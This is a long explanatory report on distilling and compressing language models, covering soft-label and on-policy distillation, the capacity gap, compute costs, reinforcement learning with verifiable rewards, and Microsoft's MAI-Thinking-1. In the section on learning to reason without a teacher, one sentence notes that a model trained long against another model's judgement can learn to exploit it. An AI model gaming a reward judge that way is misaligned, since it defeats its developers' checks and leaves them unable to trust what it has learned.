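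Text carries less information per token than probabilities do. If the teacher in the example wrote the sentence once, it would probably end in "cup", and the student would learn nothing about mugs. In a hundred similar sentences, "mug" would appear about 28 times and "piano" about twice. The developer therefore needs more text, but can collect it through a chat window and no longer needs access to the teacher once there are enough answers.

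A student trained this way only practises continuing text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then works out how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the most common form of the loss for a single token as

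ln q − ln p

where q is the student's probability for the token it wrote and p is the teacher's. If the student gave the token 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there again. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the loss is −0.41, and training makes the token more likely.

Averaged over everything the student might write, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models' roles swapped. The soft-label loss is high when the student gives low probability to text that is likely under the teacher, whereas the swapped version is high when the student writes text that is unlikely under the teacher. Under the swapped version, the student can therefore leave out some of the teacher's likely outputs with little penalty. This suits a model that needs to produce one good answer, but it suits general text prediction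 much less. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student on web text, swapping the roles raised the student's cross-entropy from 2.42 to 2.70.

On-policy distillation requires the longest access to the teacher. The student's answers change as it learns and the teacher has to score the new ones, so the developer must be able to run the teacher throughout training. However, the teacher needs to provide very little information at each step. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student chose worked about as well as scoring the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. An interface that returned the teacher's probabilities for text supplied by the customer would therefore be enough, but a chat window would not. Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers, used on-policy distillation in their later training.

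### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues measured how the result of soft-label distillation depends on the teacher, the student and the amount of text. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens from C4, a large collection of English web pages. Teachers and students trained on different parts of it. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In one set of runs, the researchers fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and training tokens, and in another they fixed the student and varied the teacher. They then fitted a formula to 697 results:

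L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_dir))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's cross-entropy on real text. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L_dir is the cross-entropy the student would reach if trained directly on D tokens. The remaining symbols, c₀, c₁, d₁, f₁, A, B, α, β and γ, are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the runs.

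Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall, the extra loss from copying the teacher imperfectly. The last bracket is a power law that shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. The square bracket depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could reach by itself, and its behaviour changes around L_T / L_dir = d₁, which came out at 1.315. When the teacher is much worse than the student could be by itself, the bracket makes the shortfall almost vanish, because a poor teacher is easy to copy. When the teacher is much better, the bracket is close to 1, and the factor L_T^(−c₀), with c₀ at about 2.5, makes the shortfall grow as the teacher's loss falls.

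The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1 percent, including those of students stronger than the ones used to fit it. It can also be used to predict how different teachers would affect one student, such as a model with 200 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. Without a teacher, that student would reach a loss of 2.48, according to the researchers' companion formula for direct training. The teachers' losses in the table also come from the companion formula.

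| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: 200 million parameters, 4 billion tokens | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Matched: 200 million parameters, 128 billion tokens | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Strong: 2.7 billion parameters, 54 billion tokens | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| Very strong: 12.6 billion parameters, 252 billion tokens | 1.93 | 2.48 |

The student copies the weak teacher almost perfectly, but this doesn't help it. The strong teacher gives slightly better results than direct training. With the very strong teacher, the student's shortfall roughly doubles, which cancels the teacher's advantage and leaves the student no better off than without a teacher. The last two rows differ by only about 1 percent, which is about the size of the formula's error. But the measured losses also began to rise as the teachers improved, so the effect does not depend on the formula.

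Busbridge and colleagues omitted the teacher's size and the amount of text it trained on from the formula because teachers with very different combinations of the two fell on a single smooth curve when plotted by loss. A small teacher that has trained for a long time is therefore as useful as a large one that reached the same loss more quickly, and it takes less compute to run. However, the teachers all shared one design and trained on one kind of text, so apart from size and amount of training text, they differed in little except loss.

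The experiments provide little evidence about reasoning because most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K and MMLU, which the researchers attribute to the web text. The largest teacher was also far smaller than the models that companies now distil. The researchers expect their broader conclusions to hold for output distillation, the method most people outside the large laboratories have to use, but they did not test this.

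### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

This effect is called the capacity gap. In these experiments, training the teacher longer could cause the gap, as could using a larger teacher. The divergence between teacher and student increased with every improvement in the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also prove that a better teacher can produce a worse student in a much simpler kind of model. This model adds up weighted patterns, and the sum of the squared weights is limited. Suppose the true answer consists of four patterns with a weight of 1 each, the limit is 1, and the student can represent only the first pattern. A teacher that can also represent only the first pattern gives it a weight of 1, and the student copies it exactly, so both have a squared error of 3. A better teacher that can represent all four patterns gives each a weight of 0.5 to stay within the limit, which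 reduces its squared error to 1. But the student can copy only the first pattern, with its weight of 0.5, so the student's squared error rises to 3.25.

Researchers have tried several ways to bring the teacher closer to the student. Busbridge and colleagues list two older methods. Cho and Hariharan (2019) stopped the teacher's training early, and Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) passed the teacher's knowledge through a chain of intermediate models. Both methods give the student a weaker teacher for at least part of its training.

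In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sort the training problems by difficulty and switch from weaker to stronger teachers as the problems get harder. They report better results than with sorting alone or with changing teachers alone. Their evidence that the best teacher depends on the difficulty of the problems is less convincing. They distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter student from each of three teachers, using either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the GSM8K training problems. Trained on the easy problems, the student scored 44.0 percent with the 3-billion-parameter teacher and 43.2 percent with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Trained on the hard ones, it scored 42.0 percent with the smaller teacher and 42.4 percent with the larger. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so these differences amount to about ten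 problems and five.

Another approach changes the teacher. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first trained the teacher to imitate the student's probabilities, so that its explanations would be easier for the student to follow. On a task about dates, this initially raised the student's accuracy from 30.2 to 38.5 percent. But the teacher also learned the student's mistakes. By the end, the teacher's accuracy had fallen from 59.2 to 43.8 percent, and the student's had fallen to 29.0 percent. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the teacher both for correct answers and for answers to which the student assigns high probability. With soft-label distillation from a 3-billion-parameter teacher to a 0.5-billion-parameter student, this raised the student's average over four benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.5. With a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student,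 the average rose from 24.1 to 27.1.

Those are useful gains, but the larger student was still about 24 points behind its adapted teacher. The method also needs more access than any of the others because the developer has to retrain the teacher, which a company distilling a rival's closed model can't do.

### Students that beat their teachers

A student can also outperform its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw this when the student was larger than the teacher and trained on a moderate amount of text. With much more text, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's, since a large enough student eventually learns to copy the teacher's errors too. Their formula can't predict a student that beats its teacher, because every factor in the shortfall is positive, so the student's predicted loss is always above the teacher's. Either these students beat their teachers by less than the formula's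 error, or the formula fails for such pairs.

Whether a student can improve on its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) cites earlier mathematical work in which students did better than their imperfect teachers. A teacher's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Hara and Hino study a teacher with a systematic error, where the correct answer depends partly on a factor the teacher cannot represent. As they increase this factor's influence in their model, the student's error in copying the teacher stays exactly the same, while its error on the real task rises. A developer who tracked only how well the student matched the teacher would miss this rise.

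Real students also get information from sources other than the teacher. Most have already trained on ordinary text. When a developer checks the teacher's answers against an answer key and discards the wrong ones, the key adds information that the teacher didn't have. A student trained on the remaining answers could beat its teacher even if the teacher's errors don't cancel out.

### Does the gap hold for reasoning?

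The strongest reasoning model a developer can get may not be the best teacher for a small student. Two 2025 studies, one by Chen and others and one by Li and others (not the group behind the on-policy study), reported a gap in output distillation too. In Li's experiments, small students often learned more from weaker teachers, or from teachers that wrote short solutions, than from strong teachers that wrote long ones.

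Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated some of these experiments and also measured the students' scores before distillation, which both reports had left out. They used the published training data, which consists of the teachers' solutions to competition maths problems, and Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In most cases distillation made the student worse. The students had already had extensive training, and training on the teacher's solutions seems to have undone some of it. The original comparison between teachers therefore mostly measured how much each one harmed its students.

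The 2025 experiments by Li's group also used only problems that both teachers had solved. This helps isolate the effect of the teacher's style, but it discards the hard problems that only the strong teacher can solve, which a developer choosing a teacher would want to keep.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own test on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. They chose the 15 tasks where the teachers most outperformed the students, and trained each student on everything its teacher got right. Distillation now helped on most tasks. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost that advantage as the students grew. When they compared a teacher that writes long solutions with one of the same size that writes short ones, they found the gap in two of the ten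 tasks where distillation worked. When they compared teachers of 72 billion and 14 billion parameters, they found it in eight of eleven.

They conclude that the gap "does not consistently dominate", which seems a generous reading of eight out of eleven. But most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, so many of the eight could be noise. When they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no gap appeared reliably. They also found that the stronger teacher was at least as good as the weaker one wherever the two teachers' scores were far apart. Its advantage came mainly from solving more problems, which gave the student more examples, and much less from writing better explanations. They sensibly advise checking that distillation helps at all, then preferring the stronger teacher if it is clearly stronger.

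The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected solutions to the same maths problems from two large teachers. They trained one copy of each student on the "familiar" solution to each problem, the one to which the student assigned the highest probability, and another copy on the "unfamiliar" solution, the one to which it assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, students of every size did better with the familiar solutions. After five passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter student still did much better with them (57.6 percent on a maths test, against 44.4 with the unfamiliar ones). The 3-billion-parameter student also did much better with them, as did the 4-billion one on most tests. But the unfamiliar solutions gave better results on six of ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter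 student and on nine for the 8-billion one.

A short experiment can thus make a gap look permanent when a larger student only needs more time. Size may not be the only reason the students' results differed, because the five students came from different generations of Qwen and had different earlier training. The reported scores are also the best of up to 20 checkpoints. Still, the smallest students' failures suggest that size played a part. On one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on unfamiliar solutions repeated the question and then an incorrect answer over and over.

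The evidence supports a narrower capacity gap for reasoning than for web text. Students with about 4 billion parameters or fewer often learn more from solutions close to what they would write themselves, but this doesn't give developers a general reason to choose a weaker teacher.

### When on-policy distillation works

The on-policy experiments by Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the finding that only the teacher's loss matters. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tried two teachers with similar maths scores. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other, JustRL-1.5B, was no larger than the student and had been made by training the student further with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher but did not improve the student. With JustRL-1.5B, the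 student closed more than 80 percent of the gap between itself and its teacher.

In the reverse experiment, JustRL-1.5B was the student. When its teacher was its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to almost exactly the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B had.

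Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must offer something that the student's earlier training did not contain. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the student by making better use of the same training material, but that kind of advantage apparently doesn't transfer. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers could not directly observe what is new to a student. Novelty was hardly an issue in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, because the students began with no training and everything the teacher knew was new to them.

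The teacher also has to reason in a similar way to the student. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the tokens each model rated most likely at each step. The overlap rose from 72 to over 91 percent in a successful run and barely changed in failed ones. When the two models reasoned too differently, a student trained first on 200,000 of the teacher's answers (output distillation) and then with on-policy distillation did better than one trained with on-policy distillation alone. Training on the teacher's text can therefore bring a student close enough to benefit from the teacher's corrections.

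Long answers also make it harder for a teacher to score the student's text. The teacher has to judge each token in light of everything the student has already written, and the longer the text, the less it resembles anything the teacher would have written. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting off the student's answers at different points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, and the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread back towards the beginning.

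This could be a serious limit for agents, the systems that carry out long tasks by using software and reacting to the results. An early mistake can put a student agent in a situation the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's corrections may help little. Li and colleagues raise this concern but tested only maths. The other experiments here used web text, maths and short reasoning tasks, so how much of an agent's skill survives distillation remains largely unmeasured.

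## Could an equally good small model be trained without the teacher?

Given enough text and compute, direct training produces a small model that predicts ordinary text at least as well as a distilled one. It also takes less total compute if the developer would otherwise have to train a teacher just for that student. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In the best-known experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned much more from a large teacher's solutions than from its own attempts, but some later models have done well with reinforcement learning alone.

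### Counting the teacher's compute

Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's cost the developer counts. Busbridge and colleagues split the total into three parts. With the usual approximations, it is

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's text to get its probabilities, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The developer sets a and b each to 1 to count the corresponding compute or to 0 to ignore it, which gives four scenarios.

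| Scenario | a | b | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher free | 0 | 0 | The teacher exists and its probabilities are already on file |
| Running the teacher counted | 1 | 0 | The teacher exists but has to process the student's text |
| Training the teacher counted | 0 | 1 | The developer has to train the teacher, but will reuse its saved probabilities for many students |
| Both counted | 1 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher for a single student |

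Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation gives the better student only when text or compute is limited. Direct training catches up once there is enough of both, and the amount needed rises with the size of the student. With unlimited text, direct training reaches the lowest loss possible for a model of a given size, while distillation reaches it only with the best possible teacher for that student.

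When the developer also has to train the teacher, direct training gives a lower loss than distillation at every total compute budget. Busbridge and colleagues say they should have expected this. Direct training adjusts the student to predict the data as well as possible. If distillation did better for the same total compute, training the student to imitate a teacher would fit the data more efficiently than training it to predict the data directly.

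That is a good reason to expect the result, but it doesn't prove it. Larger models usually learn more from each token, so training a large model briefly and copying it into a small one could have beaten training a small model for a very long time. The fitted formulas suggest that it doesn't, at least for web text and models of this design.

The formulas also imply that a developer that has to pay for the teacher as well as the student should build a teacher only slightly larger than the student. With a bigger budget, it should train the teacher for longer instead of making it larger, because a large teacher is expensive to run over so much text. Nobody would build a 400-billion-parameter model just to teach one with 8 billion, but companies build models of that size for other reasons and can then use them as teachers.

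Distillation is popular despite these results partly because a developer that wants the large model anyway need not count the cost of training it, as with NVIDIA's Minitron models. Busbridge and colleagues also note that some models, including Google's Gemma models, performed better when distilled than when trained directly.

A shortage of data could also favor distillation. Beyer and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers kept improving as they imitated a teacher over thousands of passes through the same pictures. This appears to contradict the finding that direct training catches up, but the experiments on web text mostly used fresh text, which direct training needs in large amounts.

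### An 8-billion-parameter student

Suppose a company has a teacher with 400 billion parameters and plans to train a student with 8 billion, using soft-label distillation on 1 trillion tokens.

- Training the student takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Running the teacher over the same text takes 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The teacher's predictions therefore take about 17 times as much compute as the student's training, and the total is about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With that much compute, the company could train the 8-billion-parameter model directly on about 17.7 trillion tokens.

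The fitted formulas predict that direct training can produce the better small model here. The distilled student would reach a cross-entropy of about 1.90, the same as with direct training on the same 1 trillion tokens, because the capacity gap cancels the benefit of the teacher. An ideal, weaker teacher would bring the student to about 1.88, and direct training on 17.7 trillion tokens would reach about 1.84. These are rough extrapolations, since the teacher is more than thirty times larger than any that Busbridge and colleagues trained, and they cover only the prediction of web text.

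The company would also need 17.7 trillion tokens of good text. A few large developers have text on that scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Microsoft has assembled 29.2 trillion after removing duplicates. Universities and hospitals have nothing comparable, so a teacher may be easier for them to get than the data.

So far, the example has ignored the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than forty times the compute used for the distillation. The same compute could in principle train the small model on 768 trillion tokens. But that is 26 times Microsoft's whole collection, and Microsoft limits itself to eight repetitions of any dataset because further ones help less and less. An owner who wanted only the small model should therefore save most of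 the money.

The teacher compute needed per student falls quickly as more students share the same teacher. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that all the students train on the same trillion tokens, so the teacher has to process the text only once.

| Students sharing the teacher | Compute per student (FLOP) | Direct training on the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 768 trillion tokens |
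| 10 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 78 trillion tokens |
| 100 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 8.7 trillion tokens |
| 1,000 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 1.8 trillion tokens |

No company needs a thousand students, but one that sells access to its teacher can spread the teacher's cost over millions of customers. It should then assign almost none of that cost to the next student.

### Under a million examples

Output distillation takes far less compute because the student trains on far fewer tokens. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in one of the stages that produced R1. Generating 800,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in total, would take the 400-billion-parameter teacher 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Training the 8-billion-parameter student on them once would take another 3.8 × 10^20. The total is less than a hundredth of the compute for the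 soft-label run. If two of every three solutions were wrong and had to be discarded, the company would need to generate three times as many, but the total would still be only about a fortieth of the soft-label run.

Distillation takes this little compute only if the student has already been pretrained. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundred times as much as the distillation. Many developers skip this step by starting from an open model that another company has already trained. They then depend on two earlier training runs, the teacher's and the base model's.

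### Learning to reason without a teacher

A developer can also use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach a model to reason. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from its own base model using only this method, with no worked examples of reasoning.

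For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. Each answer received a reward, r, mainly for being correct, and the software converted the reward into a training signal:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

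Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown how. The finished R1 went through several further stages, including training on examples, and scored 79.8 percent. Those stages improved its readability and general helpfulness much more than its mathematics.

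R1-Zero had no reasoning teacher, but it wasn't small. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. A weaker base model might not solve enough problems to start learning from its successes. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will all fail about 85 percent of the time.

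RLVR also needs answers that a program can check. DeepSeek found it hard to build reliable rewards for tasks such as writing, where a model trained for a long time against another model's judgement can learn to exploit that judgement. A student can learn to write by imitating a teacher's essays, even if no program can check them.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

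DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open base model from Alibaba. It trained one with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other on solutions generated by R1. The distilled copy scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 percent for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. It also scored higher on graduate-level science questions (62.1 to 55.0) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark (57.2 to 40.2).

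So for a developer who could download R1, distillation was both cheaper and better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that distillation works better for 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics. It gives the usual explanation that small models have trouble finding good ways to reason but can use them once a larger model has found them. This is plausible because a model that fails most of its attempts has few successes to learn from.

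The comparison doesn't show that the smaller model needed a teacher to become as good. DeepSeek compared distillation with only one reinforcement learning run, and longer training or better problems might have narrowed or closed the gap. The base model, however, had already been trained extensively. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, roughly as much as DeepSeek used for R1's base model.

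However, some evidence suggests that more reinforcement learning might not have been enough. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarizes research in which base models matched or beat their RLVR-trained versions when both could make many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60 percent, the model becomes much more useful, but it can't do anything it couldn't do before. On this view, RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while the model can learn something new from a teacher's solutions.

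According to the same summary, some models improve even when the rewards are random. The effect appears specific to certain model families, and Qwen is the best-known case. Most of the comparisons between distillation and reinforcement learning start from Qwen models, so their results may not apply to other models.

### Later results

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result, that reinforcement learning improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters more than distillation did. The paper also compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek used. The reinforcement-learning version, an existing model called DAPO, averaged 93.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks and beat the distilled version.

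One of the three benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of primary-school problems, and scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart. DAPO reports a score of 50 percent on AIME 2024, slightly better than DeepSeek's own attempt at reinforcement learning but well below the 72.6 percent of the model distilled from R1. The reversal may therefore depend on easy tests, the choice of teacher, or both.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another reinforcement-learning model, is a better challenge to DeepSeek's result. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes that an early version, QwQ-32B-Preview, did worse than a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. But in Lotfi and colleagues' tests, the finished, unquantized QwQ-32B scored 76.7 percent on AIME problems, about as well as R1's 32-billion-parameter student, although the test conditions may have differed.

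*ReJump* (2025) compares how these two models reason. QwQ-32B explored more alternatives and checked its work more often, but it also kept reasoning more often after it had found the answer. According to the paper, the comparison isn't strictly controlled, because the two models' training data and length of training may have been very different. For the same reason, QwQ-32B's results can't establish that reinforcement learning is as good as distillation for a given amount of compute. But they do make it hard to argue that 32-billion-parameter models can reach this level only by copying a larger one.

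Developers can also combine the methods by training a small model first on a teacher's solutions and then on its own attempts, which by that point succeed often enough to be useful. JustRL-1.5B, the successful teacher in the on-policy experiments by Li's group, began as a student of R1 and then improved through reinforcement learning.

If a suitable teacher already exists, adding it to reinforcement learning may take very little extra computation. The standard method already runs a second model, a fixed copy of the student used to keep the student from changing too much. On-policy distillation runs the teacher instead. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, so the extra computation was marginal. Each step of the paper's combined method soon took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement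 learning, because the student learned from the teacher to write shorter answers. But the teacher had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so a larger model had still done the exploration first.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft made the largest recent attempt to do without other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch "without distillation from third-party models". An outside summary, *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, calls it the company's first reasoning model that wasn't distilled or fine-tuned from another developer's model.

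The model has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion for each token. It was trained on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion chosen to strengthen mathematics, science and programming and to prepare it for long documents. By the usual rule, applied to the active parameters, this took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. At the speed Microsoft reports for its 8,192 GB200 chips, about a fifth of their rated maximum, the run would take around 20 days without interruptions.

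That figure leaves out the experiments needed to plan the run. Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose the mixture of data. In an earlier generation, it also trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, to compare two mixtures, and another of that size on 30 trillion. Those three runs alone used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the final one. Not all of these runs should count toward this model's total, but a company that wants to work independently has to spend compute on mistakes and comparisons that a company with a good teacher might avoid.

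Microsoft then trained the model with reinforcement learning, sampling up to 128 answers to each problem. Much like R1-Zero, the model began this stage without having seen any worked reasoning. The finished model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, 94.5 percent on AIME 2026, 87.7 percent on LiveCodeBench and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on real programming tasks. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* reports that it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and that human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks. These results all come from Microsoft, although an outside company supplied the raters.

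Even before reinforcement learning, the base model also predicted code, science and mathematics better than Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model of about the same size, in Microsoft's tests on private text. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters, did better still.

MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence that a company can build a competitive reasoning model without training on a rival's outputs, but much weaker evidence that a small model can do without a large one. The model has almost a trillion parameters, too many to fit on a phone, and Microsoft needed a large training run of its own to replace the teacher. A company with fewer chips would have little choice but to use a teacher.

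Microsoft did use distillation, but with its own models as teachers. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and one for helpfulness and safety, then trained a single model on the text they generated. It also trained newer base models on older models' solutions to carry progress from one version to the next. Microsoft AI found that about a million solutions were enough for the new model to match the old one, and that much larger sets added little and left it less room to improve afterwards. A smaller student might not match its teacher so easily, because it could face a capacity gap that shouldn't be a problem between models of equal size.

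Microsoft says it avoids outside teachers on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It argues that imitation is faster but produces models that are harder to steer and less robust. This is possible, but to show it with MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft would have to compare the model with a version distilled from a rival's model and then trained in the same way. The company also has a commercial reason. *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI's announcement of the model and six others, describes the aim as "long term self-sufficiency".

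### AI-written text in the training data

By 2025, the web contained a great deal of text written by AI models, so a developer that trains a model on web pages is partly training it on the output of other companies' models, even without querying them. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them. It says it did not add AI-written text on purpose.

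Microsoft tried to keep AI-written text out of the training data. It did not intentionally use any in the first stages of training, and it screened web pages with a detector and manual checks. According to the technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the company removed entire sites that had large amounts of AI-written text. This filter will catch a site full of generated articles, but it can miss a generated answer on an ordinary forum. Microsoft claims only to "make an effort" to remove such text.

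Code may be a bigger gap, because it makes up 54.6 percent of the main training data and runs up to June 2025, when many programmers already used AI assistants. Microsoft lists filters for generated code, but a function accepted from an assistant can look just like one written by hand.

If just 1 percent of the 30 trillion tokens came from AI models, that would be 300 billion tokens, almost forty times as many as in the example of 800,000 long solutions. But this comparison overstates the effect, because the text would come from many models, most of them older and weaker, and little of it would be the long worked solutions to hard problems that make a distillation set useful.

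AI-written text in the base model's training data could matter even when later training uses no teacher, if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. DeepSeek thinks the mathematics and code in its base model's training data helped the model produce good attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. If AI models wrote some of that material, they contributed to the result.

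Other outside tools played a smaller part. Microsoft used a small Qwen model to find near-duplicate documents and adopted OpenAI's scheme for dividing text into tokens, but neither gave the model any answers to imitate. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* criticises the company's description of its data as clean and commercially licensed, because part of it came from the open web. The criticism is fair, but it concerns permission from the people who wrote the text, not dependence on another model.

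The AI-generated text therefore only slightly weakens Microsoft's practical claim. The company didn't need access to a rival's model, so a rival couldn't have stopped it by closing an account. But MAI-Thinking-1 isn't evidence of how good a model would be without earlier large models, because its training data probably includes text they generated.

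## What do compressed models lose that average scores hide?

A compressed model can score as well as the original on a benchmark and still answer many of the questions differently. Most of these changes affect answers in which the original had low confidence, and newly correct answers often offset newly wrong ones in the average. Other losses don't cancel out, but common benchmarks barely test for them. These include poorer recall of rare facts and worse performance in languages other than English and on long documents. There is much less evidence about performance on long agentic tasks and about whether safeguards survive compression.

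### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a model and its compressed version each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 45 | 15 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 25 |

Suppose a model and its compressed version each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but compression changes 15 answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Researchers call these changes flips. The share of identical answers is a separate measure, and in this example it could be from 45 to 70 percent, depending on how often the two models give the same wrong answer to the 25 questions they both miss.

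*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models with equal accuracy can get different questions right. If each is right 60 percent of the time, both may be right on as few as 20 percent of the questions or as many as 60 percent, so the flip rate could range from 80 percent to zero.

Their own measurements are less reliable. In one result, the original and quantized models were both right on 68.2 percent of questions. They interpret this as a flip rate of 31.8 percent, but that figure includes the questions both models missed. The accuracies they report, 80.8 percent before quantization and 71.0 after, imply a flip rate of 15.4 percent. The model lost about ten points of accuracy at 6 bits and nothing more at 4, which suggests that they scored the original differently from its quantized versions.

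Researchers can also compare the probabilities behind the answers. Besides the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, they use total variation:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Here p(y) and q(y) are the two models' probabilities for token y, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In the earlier example about a cup of tea, Student B and its teacher both choose "cup", but Student B has swapped the probabilities of "mug" and "piano", and the total variation is 0.26.

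### Students that don't match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often distilled image classifiers gave the same top answer as their teachers. This measure needs a control, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. A model with 75 percent accuracy and an unrelated one with 95 percent must agree on at least 70 percent of images. The researchers therefore distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher and checked whether it agreed with the first teacher as often as the first student did.

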